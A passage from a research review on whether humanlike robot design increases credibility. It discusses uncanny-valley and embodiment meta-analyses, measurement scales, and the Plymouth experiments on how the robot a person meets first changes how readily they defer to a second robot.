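Mori based the graph on his own experience and conjecture. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, tested it by pooling 49 studies with 3,556 participants. All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire, in which people rate how humanlike and how likeable a robot is, usually from 1 to 5. The studies provided 131 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each evaluation of a robot.

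Liking increased with humanlikeness at first, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the humanlikeness scale. The researchers found no drop, but they could not test whether one exists because hardly any of the robots seemed very human. Half of the average humanlikeness ratings were about 2.6 or lower, and almost none were above 3.5, which is roughly where Mori's valley should begin. A third of the evaluations were of a single robot, Nao, which clearly looks like a robot.

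The samples were also small, with a median of 21 people, and humanlikeness explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in liking between samples. Mara and colleagues found that people rated moving robots as more humanlike than static ones but not as more likeable. People liked robots that talked or made sounds better than silent ones, but did not reliably rate them as more humanlike. Mori had expected movement to strengthen the curve, but it did not, although only 19 of the results came from static robots.

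A second meta-analysis, by Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), came to a very different conclusion. It pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect of 1.01 (interval 0.80 to 1.22), on a scale almost identical to d. The studies covered virtual characters as well as android robots, and used ten different methods to create the images and figures.

The two results may be compatible. Mara and colleagues included only real robots, or photographs and videos of them, and excluded images that blend a human face with a robot's. Blending can produce degrees of humanlikeness that are rare in existing robots, but the software can also leave ghostly traces in the picture, so some of the unease may be a reaction to flawed images. Researchers can clearly produce unsettling near-human figures, but how often people will meet robots that have the same effect is less certain.

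Neither analysis measured whether people believe what a near-human robot tells them. The Wellington thesis concluded that how much people like a robot and how much they believe it can differ. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, examines the related question of whether eeriness reduces trust, which remains open. The uncanny valley is unlikely to explain the results for Nao and Pepper, because Finkel and Krämer's participants placed both robots near the machinelike end of the scale.

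### Robots on a screen and robots in the room

Much of this evidence comes from people who saw a robot only in a picture or video. Researchers call these robots depicted, and those that are physically present embodied. Online studies are cheaper and can include many more people, but their results may not hold for people who meet a robot in person.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that people viewed robots more positively and found them more persuasive when the robots were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. Persuasion is closer to credibility than most outcomes in this literature. However, Li looked at the direction of each result and did not calculate an average effect, so a small difference in a small study could count as much as a large one.

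In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) pooled studies that showed people the same kind of robot both in person and on a screen or in virtual reality. Across 11 studies and 642 people, they found no reliable difference in how much people attributed human traits to the robot. The average correlation was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.15.

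The results of those 11 studies still varied more than chance would explain. Q, the standard measure of total variation, was 28.11, but chance alone would have given around 10, one fewer than the number of studies. I squared, the excess as a share of the total, was (28.11 − 10) / 28.11, or 64 per cent. Physical presence probably matters in some circumstances that the researchers did not identify. They checked whether screens and virtual reality gave different results, but neither showed a reliable effect.

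Esterwood and colleagues also found no reliable difference in people's engagement with the robot or in social presence, the sense of being with another social being. These results are weaker evidence that the two kinds of robot are equivalent. For social presence, the interval ran from −0.41 to 0.16, which allows for a substantial difference. A related preprint, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants and reports no reliable effect of physical presence on people's acceptance of robots, including their trust. Its interval was narrower, from −0.02 to 0.16, so any average advantage is probably small.

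These analyses compare the impression a robot makes on a screen with the one it makes in person. They do not show whether a humanlike design adds as much credibility on a screen. A video could make every robot seem slightly less trustworthy without changing the gap in trust between humanlike and plain robots, or it could remove that gap without changing the average trust.

Researchers disagree about that gap. Xu and colleagues found that humanlike features increased trust more when the robot was physically present. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao instead found larger effects for agents without a physical body and in studies that people took part in remotely. Their analysis is newer and draws on more than four times as many people. The result from Xu and colleagues is also fragile because it comes from testing seven moderators at once on no more than 44 effects. The findings may conflict because a voice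 or face changes a bare computer program more than it changes a robot that already has a body.

Roesler and colleagues returned to the subject in *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (2023; HRI is human–robot interaction). According to Esterwood and colleagues, the results showed that physical embodiment led to higher outcomes on objective measures but not on subjective ones. Objective measures record what people do, such as where they look or how long they interact, and subjective measures are mostly questionnaires. Esterwood and colleagues did not find this difference in their own analysis, but they could test it only for engagement, with five studies of each type.

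The disagreement has led some researchers to ask a different question. *Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a *Science Robotics* paper in which Esterwood and three colleagues argue that researchers should ask when, where and for whom a virtual robot is an adequate substitute for a physical one. Lionel Robert, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests that physical presence may not matter for tasks that depend on spoken cues or persuasion. That would support the use of online studies of credibility, but it goes against Li's finding on persuasion, and Robert adds that researchers do not yet know.

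The pooled results give no strong reason to expect that people would rate the robots in video experiments like Finkel and Krämer's differently in person. It is less certain that people would act on a robot's advice in the same way. If Roesler and colleagues are right that embodiment affects behaviour but not questionnaire answers, a study that asks people to rate a filmed robot could miss an effect that would appear when a robot contradicts them in person.

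## How humanlikeness and credibility are measured

Researchers can measure how humanlike a robot is by recording its physical features or by asking people for their impressions of it. They can measure its credibility by asking how believable it seems or by observing what people do with its advice.

### Scoring robots and impressions of robots

The Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which researchers at Brown University presented in 2018, scores how humanlike robots look. According to Communications of the ACM, the researchers collected photographs of 200 kinds of robot and had 98 people rate how humanlike each one looked, from 0 to 100. They then had more than 1,000 people mark which of 18 physical features each robot had. Sixteen are features of appearance, such as eyes, hair, arms and fingers, and the other two are wheels and caterpillar tracks. By linking the features to the ratings,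 the researchers could estimate how humanlike people would find an unrated robot.

Geminoid, an android built to look like its maker, the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, scored highest at 92.6. Jibo, a small tabletop assistant, scored 1.4. A robot with only a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, or 30.1 with eyebrows. Nao and Pepper, the humanoids in many of the experiments described earlier, scored 45.9 and 42.2, so much of the evidence on "humanlike" robots concerns machines less than halfway up the scale.

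ABOT scores have the advantage of not depending on who takes part in a particular experiment. But the original raters saw only still photographs on a white background. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist at the University of Plymouth, objected that such pictures do not show a robot's movement or size. A robot's score also stays the same whether it gestures and talks or stands silent, so researchers who vary behaviour need another measure. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoSIP*, extended the database to 300 images and used a scale that instead measures whether people think, from a robot's appearance, that it could perceive and respond to them.

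The most common way to measure people's impressions of robots is the Godspeed questionnaires. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) compiled them from earlier studies. People rate a robot on five-point scales between pairs of opposite words. The five pairs for anthropomorphism are fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike and moving rigidly/moving elegantly.

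Phillips and de Visser point out that these items mix how human a robot looks with the human qualities people attribute to it. Someone who thinks an android looks natural but isn't conscious could produce the same average score as someone who thinks a plain machine looks fake but is conscious. The average therefore does not show whether a humanlike design has changed how human the robot looks to people or the qualities they attribute to it.

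Bartneck and colleagues supported the questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, and the anthropomorphism items scored between 0.86 and 0.93. But high consistency does not show that the items measure a single thing, because people who like a robot may rate it favourably on all of them. According to HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), a review by experts on questionnaires for human–robot interaction, Godspeed meets only 4 of 13 guidelines for building a scale. One missing step is a statistical test of whether the items group together as the questionnaire assumes.

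*Anthropomorphism Rasch* (HRI Scale Database, 2024) describes an alternative, a 2019 scale by Ruijten and colleagues that treats anthropomorphism as a single dimension and orders human characteristics by how readily people ascribe them to robots. Someone who credits a robot with a rarely ascribed characteristic will probably also credit it with the more common ones. Scores on this scale are easier to interpret, but they describe only what the observer attributes to the robot, so researchers still need a separate measure of the robot's design.

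### Credibility scales written for people

Credibility scales come from research on human speakers. Early studies, including work by Hovland and colleagues in 1953, divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness (Hanimann et al., 2023). Later researchers added other dimensions, such as goodwill, an idea that goes back to Aristotle.

The communication researcher James McCroskey published a scale for competence and trustworthiness in 1966, and he and Jason Teven added goodwill in 1999. McCroskey's *Source Credibility Measures* gives the full version, in which people choose a point from 1 to 7 between each of 18 pairs of opposites. The original instructions were for rating one's manager. The table gives some of these pairs and some from Godspeed's scale for perceived intelligence.

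| Scale | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Godspeed, perceived intelligence | Incompetent/competent; ignorant/knowledgeable; unintelligent/intelligent |
| McCroskey and Teven, competence | Incompetent/competent; uninformed/informed; unintelligent/intelligent |
| McCroskey and Teven, trustworthiness | Dishonest/honest; phony/genuine; unethical/ethical |
| McCroskey and Teven, goodwill | Doesn't care about me/cares about me; insensitive/sensitive; self-centered/not self-centered |

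Godspeed's intelligence items are nearly the same as the competence items in credibility scales. A study that finds a humanlike robot both more intelligent and more credible may therefore have measured much the same thing twice.

McCroskey warns against adding the three scores together, because a speaker can seem expert without seeming to care. People often rate robots well on competence but less well on goodwill, and a single credibility score would hide that difference. It could also hide the effect of a humanlike design that improved only one of the two.

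Researchers usually measure a robot's credibility with questionnaire items written about people, changing only the subject. For example, *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* (2020) adapted a competence scale to ask about the robot Nao instead of a person. Some questions written about people, such as managers, may not make sense when asked about a robot.

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think the items in trust questionnaires apply to robots. They asked 78 people in the United States to imagine that a robot that did not look human took a wrong turn while guiding them to a meeting, and later beckoned them away from an exit sign during an office fire. Each person then answered one set of questions and could mark any item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general.

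On average, people marked 34 per cent of the items about sincerity and ethics as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 7 per cent of the items about capability and reliability. About 43 per cent of the 21 people who saw "truthful", perhaps the item closest to credibility, marked it as not applicable. No one marked any item as not applicable in the other two sets, which covered willingness to rely on the robot and how well it worked.

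People who did rate the robot's sincerity interpreted the words differently. Some called it honest because a robot cannot lie, while others rated it low because a robot has no feelings. Two people with the same view of the robot could therefore give it opposite scores.

In a second study, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues had 126 people read either the fire story or a story about a humanoid that promised not to sabotage them in a computer game, then sabotaged them and apologised. Participants who could mark items as not applicable did so for 19 per cent of the sincerity and ethics items about robots in general after the fire story, and for 4 per cent after the game story. What people think robots in general can be like evidently depends on the robot they have just read about. But the robot and the story changed together, so either the humanlike body or the social situation could have caused the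 difference.

Average trust scores were about the same whether or not people could mark items as not applicable, which is reassuring for studies that compare averages. But people were more likely to choose "neither disagree nor agree" for items that many others considered inapplicable, so a middling score may mean that people couldn't judge the item rather than that they had moderate trust.

When researchers compare a humanoid with a plain robot, the humanoid could score higher on honesty because the question seems to make more sense for it, even if people are no more inclined to believe what it says. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend keeping the social items but letting people mark those that do not apply. Some newer questionnaires still lack that option. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated whether a robot "acts responsibly"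 on five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

### When one robot stands for a whole type

Many experiments use one robot to represent humanlike machines and another to represent the rest. Other differences between the two, such as size, could explain the result, as with Nao and PeopleBot. Psychologists call this the stimulus-sampling problem. A study with hundreds of participants can still have this problem, because it may test only one robot of each type.

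Labels for humanlikeness can be loose, and two studies from 2019 classified the robot Baxter differently. Tan, Reig and colleagues called it "humanoid" in *From One to Another*, an experiment on handing people over from one robot to another. Baxter has two arms and a head with a screen, and the researchers displayed a face on the screen and gave the robot a realistic voice and a name tag. Zanatto and colleagues used Baxter as the robot without humanlike features.

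Baxter can reasonably be described as either humanlike or non-humanlike. It has arms and a head, but it is an industrial machine and looks less human than a robot with legs and a moulded face. Researchers can also change how human it seems by changing what appears on its screen. In the Plymouth experiment, "non-humanlike" therefore means less humanlike than the robot Baxter was paired with, and a result for Baxter may not hold for a machine with no head or arms.

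A study that compares one humanlike robot with one that does not look human can find a difference in credibility unrelated to humanlikeness, however many people it tests. Suppose that robots of the same type differ in credibility for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. If researchers pick one robot of each type at random, the credibility gap between the two will have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points, even if humanlikeness has no effect. This standard deviation is the same with 100 participants or 10,000. With twelve robots of each type, the standard deviation of the gap between the two averages falls to 0.5 × √(2/12), or about 0.2 points.

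In *Calm beats cute*, Buchem, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 106 people about Neffy, a tabletop robot that guides breathing exercises by raising and lowering its upper body. After watching a short video of the real robot, people rated pictures of four alternative designs: a cartoonish humanoid, a meditative humanoid resembling a Buddha, a plush dog, and a machine with a light bar instead of a face.

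People found the two humanoids about equally humanlike, but they rated the meditative one 3.75 out of 5 for competence, the cartoonish one 3.45 and the machine 3.28. Only the meditative humanoid's advantage over the machine was statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only one humanoid with the machine, their conclusion about humanlike design would have depended on which humanoid they chose.

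Some studies vary a single feature on the same robot, such as whether its eyes follow the listener. This shows what caused any difference in people's responses, though perhaps only for that robot. Other studies test many robots, which can show whether a feature matters across many designs. On Robohub, Bertram Malle, one of ABOT's creators, describes a study with 24 robots that differed in their bodies, faces and surface details. TU Berlin describes a larger study in which 300 people rated pictures of all 251 robots then in ABOT, with about 30 ratings for each robot. Studies with many robots are much harder to run with physical robots, so they rely on pictures and cannot easily include conversation.

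### Rated and manipulated humanlikeness

Some researchers ask participants how humanlike and how trustworthy a robot seems, rather than deciding themselves which robots count as humanlike. The two ratings are usually positively correlated, but as with Finkel and Krämer's ratings, this does not show that humanlike design causes trust.

Buchem and colleagues showed people every pair of the four designs and asked which was more humanlike and which was more trustworthy. Each design appeared in three pairs, so it could win up to three times on each question. The coefficient linking the two was 0.58, so each extra win for humanlikeness went with 0.58 of an extra win for trustworthiness. A designer might take this as how much trust a robot would gain by being made more humanlike.

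The coefficient is weak evidence that making a robot look more human makes it more credible. Someone who likes the meditative figure may choose it on both questions, and people may see a robot as more human because they trust it. The researchers' statistical model also accounted separately for which design people were judging, so the coefficient mostly reflects differences between people looking at the same picture, which a change in design cannot explain.

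The dog won an average of 1.18 comparisons for humanlikeness and the cartoonish humanoid won 2.27, but they were almost level on trustworthiness, with 1.74 wins for the dog and 1.80 for the humanoid. If each humanlikeness win came with 0.58 trustworthiness wins, the dog would have trailed by about 0.6 instead of 0.06. The three designs that resembled living creatures did not differ significantly in trustworthiness, while the machine was far behind with 0.46 wins. People may have wanted something that looked alive to guide their breathing, whether or not it looked human. Or they may have disliked the machine, which reminded one participant of a Dalek, the killer cyborg from *Doctor Who*.

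Existing attitudes can also produce a correlation. Humanlikeness predicted ratings of warmth and competence, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Buchem and colleagues accounted for participants' experience and their interest in robots. Of these characteristics, only interest in robots mattered. The researchers did not report the same check for trustworthiness. General enthusiasm is less likely to explain that link, because someone who likes every design still has to choose one from each pair, but fondness for a particular design could.

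Randomly assigning people to different designs deals with most of these problems, because attitudes and tastes balance out across the groups. Ratings of humanlikeness are still useful in such experiments for checking whether the design had the intended effect. In Finkel and Krämer's video study, for example, people did not rate the humanoids as humanlike.

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, which pooled results, used Godspeed ratings to measure both humanlikeness and liking, so its curve does not show how much liking changes when a designer adds a particular feature.

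### Ratings and behaviour

A person can rate a robot as honest and still ignore its advice. Bartneck and colleagues warned that people who fill in a questionnaire after meeting a robot may adjust their answers to what seems socially acceptable. They considered observing behaviour much more reliable, but noted that some states of mind do not show in behaviour. Researchers can record physical signals such as heart rate during the encounter, but these show only how aroused a person is, not whether the person feels anger or joy.

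In *The robotic mentalist*, Finkel and Krämer (2022) used both ratings and behaviour. In their laboratory, 200 people talked to Pepper, which recommended gift vouchers for someone they knew. The researchers varied how well Pepper supposedly understood other people's minds and whether a company selling vouchers was behind it. Participants rated Pepper on McCroskey's scales and could buy its help in a quiz.

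The quiz had four yes-or-no questions worth 10 points each, and every 10 points would earn one euro for an animal shelter. Getting Pepper's hints for all four questions took 10 points off the score. A person who guessed could expect 20 points, while someone who used the hints and answered every question correctly would finish with 30. Using the hints made sense only for people who expected them to add more than one correct answer.

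Of the 200 people, 131 chose to buy the hints. Neither Pepper's supposed understanding of minds nor the company's involvement had a significant overall effect on the ratings or on this choice. The choice is a limited measure of credibility, because someone might buy the hints out of curiosity or because they assume the experimenters have loaded the answers into the robot. A yes-or-no decision also cannot show a small change in how much a person believes the robot.

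People who follow a robot's advice may also rate it lower if they do badly and higher if they do well. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) examined whether the outcome of people's own missions predicted how they rated a robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ratings collected only at the end of a task may reflect how the task went as well as how credible the robot seemed.

The Plymouth experiments use questionnaires and the change-rate, the share of trials in which people give up their own choice after the robot disagrees. The change-rate is closer to a measure of credibility than the questionnaires are, but people may also switch out of politeness, or because they were guessing and had no reason to prefer their first answer. It is therefore most informative for comparing robots on the same task, where people have the same reasons to guess with each robot. Politeness is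 harder to rule out, because people may be more polite to a robot that looks human.

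## Two experiments on meeting a humanlike robot first

Researchers at Plymouth University have twice tested whether a plain robot is more credible to people who have met a humanlike one first. Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues reported the first experiment in *Priming Anthropomorphism* (2016), a two-page conference paper. In 2019 they published the second, which used different robots and tested both orders of meeting. Zanatto's doctoral thesis, *When Do We Cooperate with Robots?* (2019), covers both experiments and includes the lines the robots spoke about each object.

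Participants in both experiments sat across a table from real robots, whereas most participants in the appearance studies described earlier watched videos.

### The price-judgement task

The task comes from a 2009 study by Rau, Li and Li on how culture and communication style affect people's willingness to accept a robot's recommendations. In the Plymouth version, an experimenter puts a household object on the table between the participant and the robot. The robot briefly describes the object and gives two possible prices, for example saying that it is a black mug and could cost £6.10 or £8.70.

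Suppose the participant chooses £6.10. The robot may nod and say that it agrees, or it may shake its head, say "I do not agree", and ask whether she wants to change her choice. She can then keep her price or switch to £8.70 before the game moves on to another object. Each participant plays 22 of these trials with a robot.

Participants first play a practice round with the roles reversed. They read out a description and two prices from a sheet, the robot picks a price, and they tell it whether the choice was correct. This gets people used to the game before the robot starts to question their judgement.

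The robot followed a script regardless of what the participant chose. If the script had it disagree about the mug, it would have disagreed with either price. Its objections therefore gave no information about what the mug cost, so participants could not improve their answers by working out when the robot was right. The task measures how readily people defer to a robot rather than how well they recognise good advice.

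People are more likely to defer when they are unsure, so the researchers chose objects by how much people's price estimates varied. They asked 20 people to estimate the prices of 80 common objects and kept 44, half with widely varying estimates (a standard deviation of 4.61) and half on which people largely agreed (0.69). Each robot had 11 objects of each kind, and the two robots' sets did not differ significantly in how much the estimates varied. The published results combine both kinds of object, so they do not show whether people deferred mainly when they were unsure of the price.

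The main measure is the change-rate, the share of disagreements in which the participant gives up her own choice. If the robot disagrees with her in 10 of the 22 trials and she switches in 3 of those 10, her change-rate is 0.30. The 12 trials in which the robot agreed do not count, because she had no reason to switch.

*When in Rome* (2010), by other researchers, similarly measured how far Chinese and American participants changed their decisions in response to a robot's recommendation. They were more likely to follow it when the robot behaved in ways that were normal in their own culture. The way a robot communicates can therefore affect how often people defer to it. The Plymouth researchers removed one difference in communication by giving both robots in each experiment the same voice.

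The timing of the advice also matters. In *Effects of a Social Robot's Autonomy and Group Orientation on Human Decision-Making*, Rau, Li and Liu (2013) had 48 students in Beijing make ten decisions with a robot about an imaginary shipwreck, such as how to drive away a shark. Some students had a robot that proposed an answer first, and it influenced their decisions more than the robot that commented only after the other students had decided. In the price-judgement task, the robot speaks only after the participant has committed to an answer, so low change-rates are unsurprising.

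Earlier experience with a robot affects people's attitudes to robots, so Rau and colleagues gave each student only one version of their robot. The Plymouth researchers wanted to measure this effect.

### The 2016 experiment

The 2016 experiment used the iCub, a humanoid that resembles a four-year-old child, and the Scitos G5, a plainer, wheeled robot. Fifteen people played the game only with the Scitos. Another 15 played it with the iCub and then immediately with the Scitos. The researchers expected the iCub to be more credible than the Scitos, and the Scitos to be more credible to people who had already met the iCub.

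In Zanatto's analysis of the data, people who had already met the iCub gave way to the Scitos significantly more often than people who met only the Scitos (p = .004). People also gave way to the iCub significantly more often than to a Scitos they met first (p = .009). The iCub and the Scitos that followed it did not differ reliably.

A statistically significant difference in change-rate may reflect only a small difference in what people do. For example, if a robot disagreed in half of the 22 trials, a rise in the change-rate from 0.10 to 0.20 would mean about one more changed price per person.

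The researchers also varied whether the robot looked at the object and then turned to the participant (social gaze) or stared at the object throughout (nonsocial gaze). Social gaze raised the change-rate for the iCub (p = .025) but made no significant difference for the Scitos, whether or not people had met the iCub first.

If the iCub had led people to treat the Scitos like a person in every respect, the Scitos should also have benefited from looking at them. Zanatto suggests that a humanlike gaze may not fit a machinelike body. She concludes that the credibility people give a robot for its humanlike form carries over to a plain robot, but their response to humanlike nonverbal behaviour does not.

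The experiment had no group that met the Scitos before the iCub, so it could not show whether a plain robot makes a humanlike one less credible. Everyone who met the Scitos second had just played the game once, which could have changed how they played. The thesis treats the experiment as a pilot study, and it reports 30 participants but lists only 8 men and 15 women.

### The 2019 experiment

Zanatto and colleagues designed the later experiment to test both directions. They replaced the iCub with the small humanoid NAO and the Scitos with the industrial robot Baxter, which had a simple animated face. The task and objects stayed the same. Half of the 30 participants met NAO first, and the other half met Baxter first.

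Practice might make people more willing to give way to any robot they meet second, which could explain a rise in Baxter's credibility after NAO. The prediction that NAO would be less credible after Baxter is important because practice could not explain it.

The participants were 25 women and 5 men aged 18 to 30 from the university's School of Psychology, none with previous experience of robots. Zanatto calculated that 25 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2016. But this calculation was for a simple comparison of two averages, and the researchers went on to test how the robot, the order and the gaze combined.

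The order in which people met the robots affected the change-rate in both of the predicted directions:

- Baxter had a higher change-rate when people met it after NAO than when they met it first (p = .010).
- NAO had a lower change-rate when people met it after Baxter than when they met it first (p = .047).
- When each was the first robot that people met, NAO had a higher change-rate than Baxter (p = .003).

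Across both orders, NAO and Baxter did not differ significantly. This is consistent with the other results, because each robot did better with people who started with NAO than with people who started with Baxter. For example, if NAO's change-rate were 0.30 when people met it first and 0.20 when they met it second, and Baxter's were 0.20 and 0.30, both robots would average 0.25, even though NAO would have a clear advantage among people who had never met a robot.

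The evidence for the predicted rise for Baxter is stronger than for the predicted fall for NAO. The rise has a p-value well below the usual threshold for significance, and it matches the 2016 result for the Scitos. The fall only just reaches the threshold, and the 2016 experiment has no comparable result. All three comparisons are between the 15 people who started with NAO and the 15 who started with Baxter, so they depend on the two groups having been alike to begin with.

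NAO's lead over Baxter on first meeting, together with the iCub's lead over the Scitos, is some of the best evidence that people defer more to a humanlike robot in person. Finkel and Krämer found no such advantage for NAO or Pepper over smart speakers, but their participants rated what they saw in a short video, whereas people in Plymouth had to decide whether to give way to a robot in front of them. However, the Plymouth comparisons involve only about 15 people per robot, and NAO and Baxter differ in many ways besides humanlikeness, including size.

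Gaze again had an effect only for the humanlike robot, NAO. This time, social gaze raised NAO's change-rate only when people met NAO first (p = .001). It had no significant effect when they met NAO after Baxter, or on Baxter's change-rate in either position. Zanatto and colleagues conclude that social gaze works only if people already see the robot as humanlike, and that meeting Baxter first stopped them from seeing NAO that way. They consider this consistent with Guthrie's idea that people attribute human qualities to a thing unless its features rule them out.

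On this reading, meeting Baxter weakened the effect of NAO's social signals, but meeting NAO did not make Baxter's signals effective. Baxter's gaze never had an effect, so the proposed generalisation applied to how often people deferred to Baxter but not to how they responded when it looked at them.

### What the questionnaires found

After interacting with each robot, participants in the 2019 experiment filled in the Godspeed questionnaires and short scales for likeability, trust and credibility. Zanatto and colleagues treated these measures as secondary to the change-rate. In the table, "no change" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

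| Scale | NAO compared with Baxter | Baxter after NAO, compared with Baxter first | NAO after Baxter, compared with NAO first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (both versions) | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Anthropomorphism | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Animacy | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Trust | Higher | No change | No change |
| Perceived safety | Higher | No change | No change |
| Perceived intelligence | No difference | No change | No change |
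| Credibility | No difference | No change | No change |

People who had just met NAO liked Baxter more and found it more humanlike and more alive than people who met Baxter first. This is the most direct evidence that NAO changed how people saw Baxter, because the ratings are about Baxter itself. The ratings also fit the change-rates, which were higher for Baxter when people met NAO first.

The ratings do not support the other half of the prediction. People gave way to NAO less often after meeting Baxter, but they did not rate NAO as less humanlike or less likeable. Zanatto and colleagues reply that what people do and what they report often differ, and that questionnaires may miss effects that show in behaviour. That is possible, but the only evidence that a plain robot lowers the standing of a humanlike one is the drop in NAO's change-rate, which was only just significant.

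The credibility scale, which matters most here, showed no effect of either the robot or the order. Participants answered its 12 items consistently (Cronbach's alpha = 0.89), so an unreliable questionnaire probably doesn't explain the result. Six of the items concern competence, such as incompetent/competent and uninformed/informed. The perceived intelligence scale, which measures much the same thing, showed no effect either. Participants apparently did not think that NAO knew more about prices than Baxter, even though those who met NAO first gave way more often.

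The other six credibility items concern character, such as dishonest/honest and selfish/unselfish. McCroskey's warning against adding different dimensions of credibility together applies to this scale, because if a robot seemed more honest but no more competent, the average could hide the gain. The researchers did not report the two sets of items separately.

The evidence that credibility passes from one robot to another comes from the change-rate alone. On the trust questionnaire, people rated NAO above Baxter, and the order in which they met the robots made no reliable difference. The statement in the article's summary that people are more likely to trust a less humanlike robot's judgements after meeting a humanlike one therefore refers to the change-rate, not the questionnaire ratings.

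The researchers also used the change-rate as an indirect sign of anthropomorphism, reasoning that earlier work had shown that people find humanlike robots more credible. The pooled results on appearance weaken that assumption. People might also defer to NAO out of politeness, without thinking of it as a person or believing it knows much about mug prices.

### The proposed use

Zanatto and colleagues conclude that what people attribute to the first robot they meet carries over to similar robots, even when some of their features do not fit the first impression. In her thesis, Zanatto sums this up as "you look like that nice robot, so I like you too".

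The researchers are mainly thinking of care for older people. They argue that robots could do much to help in health and social care, but that the work often rules out a humanoid shape. They therefore propose that people meet a humanlike robot before the practical one. Most people have not yet met a robot, so they think there is still time to choose which kind people meet first.

The same findings would be a reason not to introduce robots in the opposite order. If a hospital patient's first robot is a plain machine, a humanoid tutor or receptionist she meets later might be less persuasive. The researchers do not develop this point.

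The experiments support the proposal only in part. People who had just met a humanoid deferred more often to a plainer robot about the prices of household goods. In the 2016 experiment, the plain robot followed immediately. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasts until the next day or makes people more willing to let a machine lift them out of bed. Encouraging such deference may also be unwise. The robots' objections had no connection to the real prices, so deferring more often did not improve anyone's answers. In a care home, the aim would be for people to listen to a robot when it has good reason to object.

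### Zanatto's later work

In the thesis, Zanatto describes the 2019 experiment as a reliable replication of the pilot. It reproduced three results with a different pair of robots: the humanlike robot's lead on first meeting, the plain robot's gain when it came second, and the benefit of social gaze for the humanlike robot only. Using new robots makes it less likely that the pattern depended on a peculiarity of the iCub or the Scitos. But the same team ran both experiments with the same task and objects, so any weakness in the task would affect both.

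Zanatto also points out that neither humanoid looked like an adult. People may not expect a robot resembling a four-year-old to know the price of a wok, and they may see NAO as a toy. A more adult-looking robot might therefore have a larger effect on how people respond to the next robot. She proposes testing this, and also whether dealing with a human first would make people more willing to accept a robot's suggestions. Testing a human adviser could show whether the gain depends on people grouping the two advisers together as robots.

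The remaining experiments in the thesis tested when humanlike behaviour makes people cooperate, rather than the effect of meeting order. In one, 122 people played an investment game with NAO. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 units of play money and decided how much to hand over. The robot received three times that amount and returned a percentage of it. If a player invested 5 units, the robot received 15, and at a return of 30 per cent the player got back 4.50 units.

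Players broke even when the robot returned a third of what it received. A "generous" robot returned 50 to 80 per cent, so players always gained. A "mean" one returned 0 to 30 per cent, so they lost money whenever they invested. Zanatto found that a natural human voice and joint attention, in which the robot directs its gaze and gestures to what the player is doing, helped when the robot was mean. When it was generous, these features brought no benefit, and people were content with a more machinelike partner.

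Her explanation is that people look for human qualities in a robot when it does not behave as they hoped, and have little need for them when it does. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo similarly argue that people anthropomorphise partly to predict what an agent will do. If the same holds outside the game, the plan to introduce care robots by way of a humanoid would help most when the care robot disappoints people, and would add little when it does its job well.

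## Whether the order effects show a generalised stereotype

People at Plymouth deferred to a plain robot more often when they had met a humanoid first. Zanatto and colleagues infer that the humanoid brought to mind a human stereotype, which people then applied to the plain robot because it belonged to the same category. This inference requires that the first robot caused the difference, rather than chance differences between the groups. It also requires that the first robot changed people's idea of robots, and not just their mood or their habits in the game.

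### What four averages can separate

In the 2019 experiment, 15 people met NAO and then Baxter, and 15 met Baxter and then NAO. This gives four average change-rates, each of which mixes several influences. Let N and B be the change-rates that NAO and Baxter would get on a first meeting. Four other quantities can raise or lower them:

- g is how much more readily the people who started with NAO give way to any robot, simply because of who they are.
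- t is the effect of playing a second time, whether through practice, boredom or tiredness.
- u is the carry-over from NAO, meaning the effect of having met NAO on how people respond to Baxter.
- v is the carry-over from Baxter, meaning the effect of having met Baxter on how people respond to NAO.

| Group | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Started with NAO | NAO: N + g | Baxter: B + g + t + u |
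| Started with Baxter | Baxter: B | NAO: N + t + v |

Subtraction then gives the order effects:

- Baxter's gain from coming second is (B + g + t + u) − B = g + t + u.
- NAO's change from coming second is (N + t + v) − (N + g) = t + v − g.
- The robot-by-order interaction, which is the difference between those two, is (g + t + u) − (t + v − g) = u − v + 2g.

Practice cannot produce the interaction as long as it affects scores for both robots equally, because the effect of playing twice then cancels out. This is a strength of the 2019 design. The interaction still combines the difference between the two carry-over effects, which the researchers wanted to measure, with twice the difference between the groups. The group difference counts double because the same 15 people supply both NAO's first-game score and Baxter's second-game score.

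Adding up the rows of the table gives the same result. The interaction is the NAO-first group's total over both games minus the Baxter-first group's total, so it compares how often two separate groups of 15 people gave way.

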